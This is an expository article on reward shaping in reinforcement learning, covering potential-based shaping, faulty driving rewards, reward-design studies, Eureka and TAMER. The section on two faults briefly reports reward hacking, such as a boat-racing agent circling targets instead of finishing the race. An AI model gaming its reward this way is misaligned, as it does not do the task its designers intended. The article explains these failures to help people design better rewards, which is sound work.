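# Using human demonstrations and preferences in reinforcement learning to reduce hand-crafted reward shaping

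## Reward shaping and how it can change what an agent learns

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In most applications, a designer has to write the rule that produces the reward. Many designers combine a task reward, which defines success, with extra rewards for anything that looks like progress, so that the agent learns sooner. Adding these extra rewards is usually called reward shaping.

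Badly chosen extra rewards can teach the agent unwanted behaviour. One response is to rely less on hand-written formulas and more on people, who can signal approval while the agent acts, demonstrate the task, offer advice, or choose the better of two examples of behaviour. Some arithmetic about rewards makes it easier to see what this human input replaces and which errors it can repair.

### States, actions and Q-values

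The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward for each such transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards that the agent collects, with later rewards counting for less:

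return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps later adds about 0.35 to the return. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

In a corridor of four cells, an agent starts three steps from the goal. It can step forward or back, except in the start cell, where it can only step forward. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives 0. An agent that walks straight to the goal receives rewards of 0, 0 and 1, so with a discount factor of 0.9 its return is 0.9² = 0.81.

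The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected discounted sum of future reward after taking that action there. The agent does not know these values at the outset. In Q-learning, a classic algorithm, it keeps a table of estimates and corrects one entry after every step. If action a led from state s to state s′ and paid r, the correction is

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracket holds the gap between the old estimate and a fresher one, built from the reward just received and the best Q-value in the next state. The learning rate α sets how much of that gap the agent closes at once.

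Suppose α = 1 and the table starts at zero. Until the agent first enters the goal, every update leaves the table unchanged. The step into the goal then changes only the value of stepping forward from the last cell, which becomes 1. On the second run, the value of stepping forward from the previous cell becomes 0.9, because that step leads to a cell whose best Q-value is 1. If the agent walks straight each time, the forward step from the start gets its correct value, 0.81, on the third run.

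### Why sparse rewards make learning slow

A sparse reward is a task reward that has the same value, often zero, almost everywhere and differs only at rare events such as reaching the goal. The corridor's reward is sparse, which delays learning in two ways. The agent must first reach the goal by chance, and the reward's effect must then spread back through the table, cell by cell. With random steps, first reaching the goal takes an average of nine moves in this corridor and 10,000 in a corridor of a hundred steps.

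Randløv (1998) describes a less artificial case in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). An agent learned to balance a simulated bicycle when its only feedback was a punishment each time the bicycle fell over. At every time step, the agent received the bicycle's lean, the first and second derivatives of that lean, and the handlebars' angle and angular velocity. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to lean into the turn. Training stopped once an agent could stay upright for 1,000 seconds, which took about 500 falls on average. In one run, the longest ride among the first 151 attempts was 7 metres.

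Randløv attributed the slow learning partly to how rarely the agent received any evaluation. She also saw an advantage in this, because the trainer has to specify only which states are good and which to avoid, and doesn't need to know the right action in any of them.

Shaping gives up some of that advantage to speed up learning, since the designer has to define progress. The idea comes from animal training. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides from Brown University, gives the example of teaching a dog to fetch its owner's slippers. An owner who waits for the dog to complete the whole task may never get to give a reward, so the owner first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up. In reinforcement learning, the designer adds a bonus F to the task reward R, and the agent learns from R + F. A bonus for each forward step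 in the corridor would give the agent something to learn from on its first move.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

The harder version of the bicycle problem is to balance and also ride to a goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, took it on with a bonus. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and imposed no penalty for driving away from it. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Randløv and Alstrøm remarked that their own reward function favoured this, in a passage that Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reproduces. On one half of each circle the bicycle heads towards the goal and earns the bonus, and on the other half it heads away and loses nothing. (Some twenty years later other researchers,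 using newer algorithms, trained a single agent to balance and steer to a target with no shaping at all.)

The corridor has the same problem if the agent gets a bonus of 1 for each step closer to the goal and no penalty for stepping back. Walking to the goal earns bonuses of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 and the discounted goal reward of 0.81, for a total of 3.52. An agent that steps back and forth between the first two cells forever never reaches the goal but earns 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26. It earns even more, 5.74, by walking to the cell next to the goal and oscillating there. A learning algorithm that learns this last policy has worked correctly, because the policy is optimal for the reward it received.

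Walking to the goal remains the best policy in this corridor as long as the bonus for each forward step is below about 0.27. Above that, oscillating is better. A designer could in principle lower the bonus below this threshold, but the threshold depends on the discount factor and the goal reward. In a larger problem, it also depends on transitions that the designer may not know, which is often why reinforcement learning is used.

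### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of bonus that needs no such tuning. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, as a rough guess of how promising the state is. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is then the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one:

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

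Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, likens the potential to a topography over the states. The agent gains a bonus for climbing and loses about the same amount on the way down. Ng and colleagues proved that a bonus of this form leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the task reward. This property is called policy invariance.

The derivation is short. Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. The discounted sum of its bonuses is

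[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the term −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way one bracket later, and so on down the line. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Only the two ends survive:

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first of these terms shrinks to zero as N grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the state where the agent starts. The bonus therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and doesn't change how the policies rank.

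If the potential in the corridor is minus the distance to the goal, the start has a potential of −3, and every policy's return from there rises by 3. The three forward steps receive bonuses of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, while a step back from the second cell to the start receives a penalty of 0.7.

| Reward | Walk to the goal | Oscillate between the first two cells |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 0.81 | 0.00 |
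| Bonus of 1 per forward step, no penalty for stepping back | 3.52 | 5.26 |
| Potential-based bonus, Φ = −distance | 3.81 | 3.00 |

Walking to the goal is ahead by 0.81 under the task reward alone and by 0.81 again under the potential-based bonus.

When γ = 1, no cycle through the states can yield a net gain from the shaping. This is a common explanation of the theorem, which Wiewiora also gives, but with discounting a cycle can yield a net gain. One trip from the start cell to the second cell and back earns 1.2 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.57, and repeated trips add up to the 3.00 in the table. This gain doesn't favor the loop, because an agent that does anything else collects the same 3.00 from the shaping.

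Klassen presents a second proof using the Bellman equation, which optimal Q-values satisfy. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging shows that the optimal Q-values under the shaped reward are the original ones minus Φ(s). This subtracts the same amount from every action in a state, so the best action doesn't change. The identity also holds for policies that are not optimal, so a policy that falls slightly short of the optimum under the shaped reward falls short by the same amount under the original reward.

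### The conditions, and what "necessary" means

The derivation dropped the term γᴺΦ(s_N) by assuming that the agent goes on forever. Most experiments stop each episode at a goal or after a fixed number of steps, so the term remains. It also depends on the agent's actions, because they determine where the episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a counterexample with two terminal states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the state before them has a potential of 0. The shaped rewards for entering them are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so for any γ above 10/99 the agent learns to prefer the state whose actual reward is 0.

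Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in whichever state an episode ends, for that episode only. In the corridor, Φ is then 3 − distance everywhere except the goal, where it is zero. The first two forward steps now earn shaping rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, and the step into the goal earns −2. The discounted sum is 0.9 + 0.72 − 1.62 = 0, which matches the theorem's −Φ(s₀) because the start cell has zero potential. The final penalty cancels the bonuses that the agent collected on the way.

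According to Klassen, when γ = 1 the theorem also requires an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and which gives no further reward, and every policy must reach that state with probability 1. The classical result also assumes that the potential stays fixed during training. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that current systems often break this assumption because value estimates improve and feedback shifts while the agent learns. However, Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that a time-varying potential Φ(s,t) can also preserve the optimal policies, according to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025).

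Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential form is necessary in a specific sense, which *Robusta* (2021) restates in full. If a bonus is not potential-based, then there exist some transition probabilities and some task reward for which no optimal policy under the shaped reward is optimal for the task. Such a bonus may still be harmless in a particular problem, as the bonus of 0.1 per forward step is in the corridor. The abstract of Ng and colleagues' paper likewise states that other transformations may yield suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the decision process. A designer who knows the environment therefore has more freedom in choosing a bonus, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

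### Learning speed and initial Q-values

The theorem doesn't address how fast the agent learns, which was the reason for adding a bonus. Wiewiora made the link between the potential and learning speed precise by comparing two Q-learning agents. One receives potential-based bonuses, while the other receives none but adds Φ(s) to all its Q-values for state s before training begins. He proved that, given the same experiences, the two agents make identical changes to their Q-values, so these differ only by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Any method of choosing actions that depends only on differences between Q-values therefore gives both agents the same probability of choosing each action. These methods include the greedy rule (take the action with the highest Q-value), the ε-greedy rule (do so most of the time, otherwise act at random) and the softmax rule (pick better actions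 with higher probability). Wiewiora concluded that for problems small enough for a table, the designer may as well set the initial Q-values and leave the bonus out.

A potential is thus a first guess at the Q-values, and a poor guess can make learning very slow. When the initial Q-values are below the true ones, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach a goal for the first time. Optimistic initial values make this time polynomial in a deterministic environment.

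Even in the corridor, the choice of potential can determine whether the agent reaches the goal. Suppose a greedy agent with α = 1 always breaks ties between Q-values the wrong way. It reaches the goal in seven steps with Φ = 3 − distance (and zero at the goal), but never reaches it with Φ = −distance. Both potentials leave the optimal policy unchanged, and they differ only by a constant except at the goal. With Φ = −distance, the initial Q-values are −3 in the start cell and −2 in the next one. The first step forward raises the value of that action to 0.9 × −2 = −1.8. When the agent then steps back, the value of stepping back becomes 0.9 × −1.8 = −1.62. This is higher than the −2 for the untried step forward, so the agent steps back every time from then on. An occasional random action would free it, but reaching the goal would take longer.

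Recent papers also distinguish between which policy is optimal and how quickly an agent learns it. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the amount of experience an agent needs can vary with the choice of potential, even though the optimal policy is guaranteed to stay the same. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), which derives potentials from a language model's judgements, adds that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily and may direct exploration away from the useful parts of the state space. Even sensible potentials may help only a little. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that training a simulated humanoid robot converged only marginally faster with potential-based rewards than with ordinary shaping, although the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to how the designer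 scaled them.

An ideal potential Φ(s) would equal the optimal value of each state, meaning the return of the best policy from there. Klassen observes that every optimal value under the shaped reward then becomes zero and learning is easy. In the corridor, the original optimal values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. With these as potentials, each forward step gives a total reward of 0, a step back from the second cell gives −0.17, and a step back from the third gives −0.19. Each mistake lowers the reward immediately, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, explain the speed-up from shaping in a similar way, using what they call the reward horizon, which is roughly the number of decisions an agent must make before the reward distinguishes good ones from bad.

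The agent has yet to learn the optimal values, so a designer has to approximate them. Ng and colleagues did so for a grid world in which each step gives a reward of -1 and an attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which estimates the total reward still to come. For a version in which the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, they based the potential on the number of flags already collected. A designer could also derive such an estimate from recorded human demonstrations.

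### Potentials over actions

Human advice is often about actions ("brake here") and a potential over states has no room for it. Wiewiora and colleagues therefore extended the method in 2003 to potentials Φ(s,a) over pairs of a state and an action, with the bonus

F(s,a,s′,a′) = γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a)

where a′ is the action that the agent takes next. The Q-values now shift by Φ(s,a), which differs from action to action, and the agent can no longer simply pick the action with the highest learned Q-value. As *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains, it must add the advice back and choose the action with the highest Q(s,a) + Φ(s,a).

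An agent that skips this correction can do the opposite of what it was advised. In the second cell of the corridor, the true Q-values are 0.9 for stepping forward and 0.73 for stepping back. If an adviser favours the forward step and gives it a potential of 1, against 0 for the step back, the learned Q-values converge to −0.1 and 0.73, and a greedy agent steps back. Adding the potentials to the learned values restores 0.9 and 0.73.

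With the corrected choice of action, the bonus still has the same effect as setting initial Q-values. The sum Q(s,a) + Φ(s,a) follows the ordinary Q-learning update, exactly as if the agent had started with Φ(s,a) in its table and received no bonus. Good advice therefore improves the agent's early choices, and experience gradually corrects any errors in the advice.

### Two faults, and two uses of human input

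The bicycle's goal of reaching a certain place was sound, but it went in circles because the extra reward for heading towards that place changed which policy was optimal. Potential-based shaping adds reward without changing the optimal policy.

The other fault is a wrong task reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an agent that played a boat-racing game with the game's score as its reward. The score rewarded hitting targets along the course, and the agent circled through the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. The circling resembles the bicycle example, but here nobody had added a bonus that could be removed. Adding a potential-based bonus would not have helped either, because by the theorem it preserves whatever behaviour is optimal under the task reward, including behaviour that no one wants. Scoring highly on the reward through behaviour that the designer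 did not want is called reward hacking. Faulty rewards also occur outside games. Knox, Allievi and colleagues, in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, found near-universal flaws in the driving rewards that they checked.

OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of evaluative feedback from a person might have kept the boat from circling. That person would be defining the objective, while someone advising the bicycle agent would be guiding it towards a task reward that already exists. Bahrpeyma makes a similar distinction between adding to a reward and replacing it.

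When people only guide the agent, the task reward still defines success. If their input is used as a potential and the conditions above hold, their mistakes slow training but don't change the optimal policy. Training time is limited in practice, so bad guidance can still leave the agent with a poor policy when training ends, though more training would correct it.

When human input defines the objective, more training cannot correct errors in that input, because there is no separate task reward. A potential-based bonus cannot define the objective, because without a task reward it gives every policy the same return, −Φ(s₀). Human input that defines a goal must therefore take another form, to which the theorem's guarantee does not apply. For example, a person watching the agent in the corridor might give an approval of 1 for each forward step and nothing for each step back. If that approval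 is the only reward, walking to the goal earns 2.71, while pacing between the first two cells earns 5.26.

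## Hand-written rewards for driving and other tasks, and how they fail

Driving has no built-in score, so whoever writes the reward needs a single number that accounts for reaching the destination, avoiding collisions, obeying the law, saving fuel and not frightening the passengers. Knox and colleagues examined the rewards in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, including every one they had found at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They chose ten of the papers for closer study and asked their authors for missing details, since only one of the ten fully described its problem.

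They tested the rewards with eight sanity checks. A reward that fails any of the first five has a fault, while failing one of the last three is only a warning.

| What the check looks for | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Shaping without a safety guarantee | 13 of 19 used shaping; of these, the 8 studied closely offered no guarantee |
| Higher return for crashing than for staying parked | 7 of 9 |
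| More tolerance of crashes than people have | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes that agents learn to exploit | One mild case |
| Missing attributes, such as passenger comfort | 10 of 10, by a subjective judgement |
| The same outcome counted twice | No count |
| Design by trial and error | 8 of 8 whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description of the problem | 9 of 10 |

The two checks on crashes cover nine papers because a collision appeared impossible in the tenth paper's task. For the simpler check, Knox and colleagues picked two trips that almost anyone would rank the same way. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it never leaves its parking space.

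The reward published with the driving simulator CARLA is one of the seven with this flaw. It gave 1 for each metre of progress and a little for gaining speed. It deducted 2 for straying fully into the opposite lane and 0.00002 for total collision damage, equal to the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. On a one-kilometre route, the crash scores about 501 and the parked car scores 0. A completed trip scores 1,003, so the agent still has a reason to avoid crashing, but an agent that drives badly has no reason to stay parked.

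### How much risk a reward accepts

A reward function can rank staying parked above crashing and still favor driving when the risk of a crash is far too high. Suppose a completed trip earns 10, a crash earns −40 and staying parked earns 0. If a fraction q of trips ends in a crash, driving earns 10(1 − q) − 40q = 10 − 50q on average. This is positive whenever q is below 0.2, so a car that maximizes average reward would still drive even if it crashed on one trip in six.

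Knox and colleagues call the break-even probability the indifference point and convert it into kilometres per collision. At q = 0.2, the car completes four trips for every crash and covers half a trip before crashing. With 10-kilometre trips, that makes one collision every 45 kilometres. To move the break-even point to one crash in a million trips, the crash penalty would have to be about 10 million.

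Only two of the nine rewards ranked the parked car above the crash. One, for crossing intersections, gave −0.01 per time step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. A crash then returns −10.1, waiting until time runs out returns −1 and a successful crossing returns 0.8. Crossing and waiting break even, with equal expected returns, when 16.5% of crossings end in a crash, or one crash every 0.11 kilometres. The other reward broke even at one crash every 1.02 kilometres, which made it the strictest of the nine. Even under that reward, driving scores higher than parking for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. These figures depend on assumed routes and speeds, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. But the gap is so large that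 better assumptions would be unlikely to close it.

Designers have a reason to keep collision penalties low: if the penalty is huge, an agent that drives badly may correctly learn that it is better off not moving, and then it never improves. Knox and colleagues reply that the task reward should reflect the real risk tolerance, whatever the agent's current skill. A designer could start with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or use a lower collision penalty as temporary shaping and raise it to its true value as the agent improves.

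### Shaping mixed into the task reward

The reward functions in the 13 papers with shaping encouraged particular ways of driving. They penalised leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes or steering anything but straight ahead, and one rewarded overtaking. Such rules can be harmful in some situations. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

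Knox and colleagues accept shaping but recommend writing it separately from the task reward, using a form with a guarantee such as policy invariance, and reporting the agent's return under both. None of the eight shaped rewards they studied in detail separated the two. Without that separation, a designer who sees faster learning may not notice that the shaping has lowered the best performance the agent can reach. The designers of the racing-game agent did notice this problem. They rewarded the car for staying near the middle of the track, and reported that it did so instead of taking the best line.

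It is not always clear what counts as shaping. Some US states require drivers to keep right unless they are passing, so a bonus for keeping right could be part of the task there but only shaping elsewhere. Attributes that clearly belong to the task are also hard to specify. A seemingly reasonable reward for the proportion of the route covered gives the same average to a car that always stops halfway and to one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Knox and colleagues would prefer the second for their own commutes.

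### What trial and error does to a reward

Most designers write a reward, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does and adjust the numbers. In a survey of 24 experts reported in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), 92% said they had designed their latest reward this way. Booth and colleagues suspected that this process overfits the reward to one learning algorithm, so that it works poorly with others.

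They tested this in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent moves, eats or drinks on each of 200 steps. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 per step. Its score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. A reward function assigns a number to each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The task reward is (0, 0, 1, 1).

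Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 versions of these four numbers, ten agents for each, and ranked the versions by the agents' scores. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the versions again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlations were between 0.04 and 0.12. When they compared four learning algorithms on a smaller set of 107 rewards, the correlations were between −0.08 and 0.25. With the reward (−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1), one algorithm accumulated an average score of 232,055 over training and another accumulated 107.

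Averages over ten runs are noisy, and noise pulls correlations towards zero, so the rankings may be somewhat more stable than they appear here. But the largest gaps remained statistically significant when Booth and colleagues repeated those cases 1,000 times for Q-learning and 30 times for the slower algorithms.

The user study had 30 participants from four US research universities. Most were doctoral students, and all had some training or research experience in reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty, with a bonus payment for the ten best agents. Although every available algorithm could learn from the task reward alone, 97% of participants added shaping.

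Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy under each submitted reward and compared its score with that of the best policy under the task reward. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53%) had written a reward that failed to describe the task, even though the world had just 16 or 36 cells and they had only four numbers to choose.

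The evidence that participants overfitted their rewards is weaker. Among the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice. But Booth and colleagues counted participants if this happened with any of three standard algorithms, whichever algorithm they had been using, so each participant had several chances to be counted as overfitting.

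The participants' comments help explain the invalid rewards. Most participants (83%) ranked the four conditions from worst to best and assigned numbers to match. One reasoned that not being thirsty was better than not being hungry and submitted (−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1). Under this reward, an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 on every step. If it sets out for the food, it may become thirsty on the way and lose 1 per step until it gets back to the water, so the best policy is to drink forever. The numbers are a sensible ranking of single moments, but the agent maximises their sum, as the bicycle agent did when it rode in circles. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. Knox and Stone had earlier found the same short-sighted habit in non-experts who trained agents with feedback.

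Booth and colleagues suggest defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm that the designer may tune freely. This would make comparisons between algorithms fairer, but it would not help the participants who misdescribed the task. In Hungry Thirsty, the researchers could detect those errors only because they had a correct score for comparison.

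### Checking a reward against human rankings

When no correct score exists, a person may still be able to say which of two trips was better. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such judgements into a measure of how well a written reward matches what someone wants. They call it the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of recorded behaviours, the reward gives each behaviour a return, and the coefficient compares the two orders with the same rank correlation that Booth and colleagues used:

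coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

Here P is the number of pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number that appear in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's judgement.

In Muslimani and colleagues' example, a safe trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 9 − 5 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably rank it below. The reward and the person agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. With the CARLA returns for the same four cases, the crash also ranks above staying parked, and the coefficient falls to (4 − 2)/6 ≈ 0.33.

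Unlike the indifference test, the coefficient doesn't require an estimate of an acceptable crash rate. But it counts every pair equally, so a score of 0.67 could reflect disagreement about a crash or about something trivial. Muslimani and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged for behaviours without a fixed end, if the behaviours being compared have the same distribution of starting states. This follows from the telescoping sum behind the shaping theorem.

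Eleven practitioners tested the coefficient by choosing between pairs of ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. When they saw only the rewards and a ranking of 12 recorded behaviours, they picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% with the coefficient added, and to 95% with an additional plot of the disagreements. Their average workload rating, on a seven-point scale, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient and 1.83 with the plot as well. However, the ranking that stood in for an expert's opinion came from the true task score, so the study shows how useful the coefficient is when the ranking contains no mistakes.

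*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) also tested writing a reward, which is harder than choosing between two finished ones. Another 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. This time one of the researchers had judged 148 pairs of video clips by eye. All participants could see the return of both clips in each pair, and six of them also saw the coefficient after every change. Agents trained on those six participants' rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five participants' rewards. Because the groups were so small, the standard errors were large (18 and 20 percentage points), and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.042, one-sided test).

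The coefficient saved little work. Participants who saw it adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the rest, so Muslimani and colleagues went on to have a program fit the reward to the comparisons. For people who still write rewards by hand, the check covers only the behaviours that were ranked. A reward can score a perfect 1 and still be wrong if none of those behaviours contains the loophole that an agent later finds.

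### Rewards written by language models

A designer can also have a language model write the reward. The best-known early system that does this is *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which uses GPT-4. GPT-4 received the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task, and wrote 16 candidate rewards as short programs. Eureka trained an agent on each one that ran and scored the agent with a fitness function, a measure of success supplied in advance. GPT-4 then received the best candidate and a record of how each part of that reward had changed during training, and wrote 16 revisions. Five independent searches of five rounds each produced 400 candidates per task.

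The test set had 29 tasks with ten kinds of simulated robot, and the benchmarks already included rewards written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. Ma and colleagues state that Eureka outperformed these rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Their breakdown shows that the 83% may include ties, because it counts the 24 tasks on which Eureka did at least as well as the human reward (all nine in one group and 15 of 20 in the other). The learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which makes the result more impressive.

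Eureka automates trial and error, so Booth and colleagues' concerns apply to it too. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a reward's effectiveness depends on the algorithm, but they trained every final reward for a given task with the same algorithm and settings, so their comparison doesn't show how well the rewards would work with a different algorithm. Eureka's programs also mix shaping into the reward, and the method doesn't guarantee policy invariance. For example, one program for turning an object to a target angle adds a bonus for keeping the fingertips close to the object.

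Eureka also has a more basic limit, which is that someone still has to supply the fitness function. On the 20 two-handed tasks, this was a simple test of success or failure. Eureka thus automates the work of making a sparse reward learnable, but it does not solve the problem of defining success where no one has a reliable score, as in driving. If the fitness function is wrong, the search will favour rewards that produce the wrong behaviour more efficiently. Ma and colleagues also let people use their own judgement to steer the process through written comments.

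Later systems search differently. RF-Agent organises the search as a tree, R* evolves the structure of the reward and tunes its parameters, and ORSO selects among candidate rewards while the agent is training. *ROOT* (2026), a paper on rewards for user-specified behaviour, cites all three. Any such search needs a way to tell which candidate produced the better behaviour. REvolve, which both *ROOT* and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) cite, uses human feedback to guide how its rewards evolve.

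## Human approval in place of a reward function: TAMER on Tetris and Mountain Car

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, then at the University of Texas at Austin, developed TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a framework in which an agent learns from a person's approval instead of a reward formula. Agents still learn from a formula when the reward is checked against human rankings or written by a language model. In TAMER, a person watches the agent and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad, and the agent learns to do whatever it predicts the person will approve of. Knox and Stone tested this on Tetris in *TAMER* (2008). Their *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) added a way to handle delayed key presses and a second task, Mountain Car. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the methods now common in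 training language models, counts TAMER among the first papers with a similar approach.

Knox and Stone call their method shaping in the sense that animal trainers use the word. A TAMER agent never receives a task reward, so the trainer's signal isn't added to one. The term has caused some confusion. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, classifies TAMER as reward shaping, while Bahrpeyma classifies it as replacing the reward. Bahrpeyma's label fits better, because the trainer's approval alone determines which behaviour is correct, and trainers can change their minds during training.

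### How the agent learns from key presses

Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has some function H(s,a) in mind, which gives the approval that action a deserves in state s. The agent builds an estimate of it, written Ĥ(s,a), which is a simple reward model. In their experiments, the estimate was a weighted sum of features (numbers that describe the state and the action):

Ĥ(s,a) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

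In the basic version, the agent repeats three operations at every time step:

1. It adds up the key presses since the last step into a number h, which is positive for approval and negative for disapproval.
2. If h is not zero, it computes the error h − Ĥ for the action that the trainer was judging, and changes each weight by α × error × feature.
3. It predicts the approval for every action available in the new state and takes the action with the highest prediction.

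The second operation is supervised learning, which fits a function to labelled examples. Each action is an example, and the trainer's key presses are its label.

In Tetris, the player stacks falling pieces in a grid. A full row disappears, and the game ends when the stack reaches the top. Suppose all weights start at zero, α is 0.1, and the agent drops a piece that creates two holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above them). The trainer presses the negative key once, so h = −1. The model had predicted 0, so the error is −1, and the weight on new holes becomes 0.1 × (−1) × 2 = −0.2. From this feature alone, the agent now predicts −0.2 for a placement that adds one hole and −0.4 for one that adds two. The same weight applies to every board, including ones the agent has never seen, so it can learn a lot from a few key presses.

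The agent doesn't update when h is zero, because silence may mean that the trainer has looked away or has left satisfied. It explores in response to disapproval rather than by taking random actions. Disapproval lowers the prediction for one action until another action has a higher prediction. This fails for good actions that the trainer doesn't know about, and Knox and Stone accept that such cases need another method of exploration.

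The predictions only have to rank the actions in each state in the same order as the trainer's approval does. Knox and Stone also expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved, so that the same move would earn less approval. They therefore recommended learning methods that update after every signal and can adapt to changing feedback, although they had not tested whether trainers behave this way.

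### Why the agent doesn't look ahead

A TAMER agent considers only the approval for its next action. On their *Supplemental site for Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), Knox and Stone explain how to convert a standard algorithm, Sarsa(λ), into TAMER. Sarsa resembles Q-learning but updates towards the Q-value of the action that the agent actually takes next, and λ controls how far back each correction spreads. The main changes are to replace the reward with h and to set the discount factor to 0. In the Q-learning rule, the same changes give

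Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[h − Q(s,a)]

so the Q-value becomes a running estimate of the approval for a single action.

In the four-cell corridor, this stops the agent from pacing back and forth to collect approval for its forward steps. A TAMER agent predicts approval of 1 for stepping forward and 0 for stepping back, so it walks to the goal.

Knox and Stone argue that the agent can ignore the future because the trainer has already considered it. An agent that learns checkers from wins and losses has to work out which of its many moves mattered. A human trainer can disapprove of a bad move immediately, even if it loses no pieces, because the trainer foresees where it leads. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) use this example in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* and present the idea as a conjecture they had not tested.

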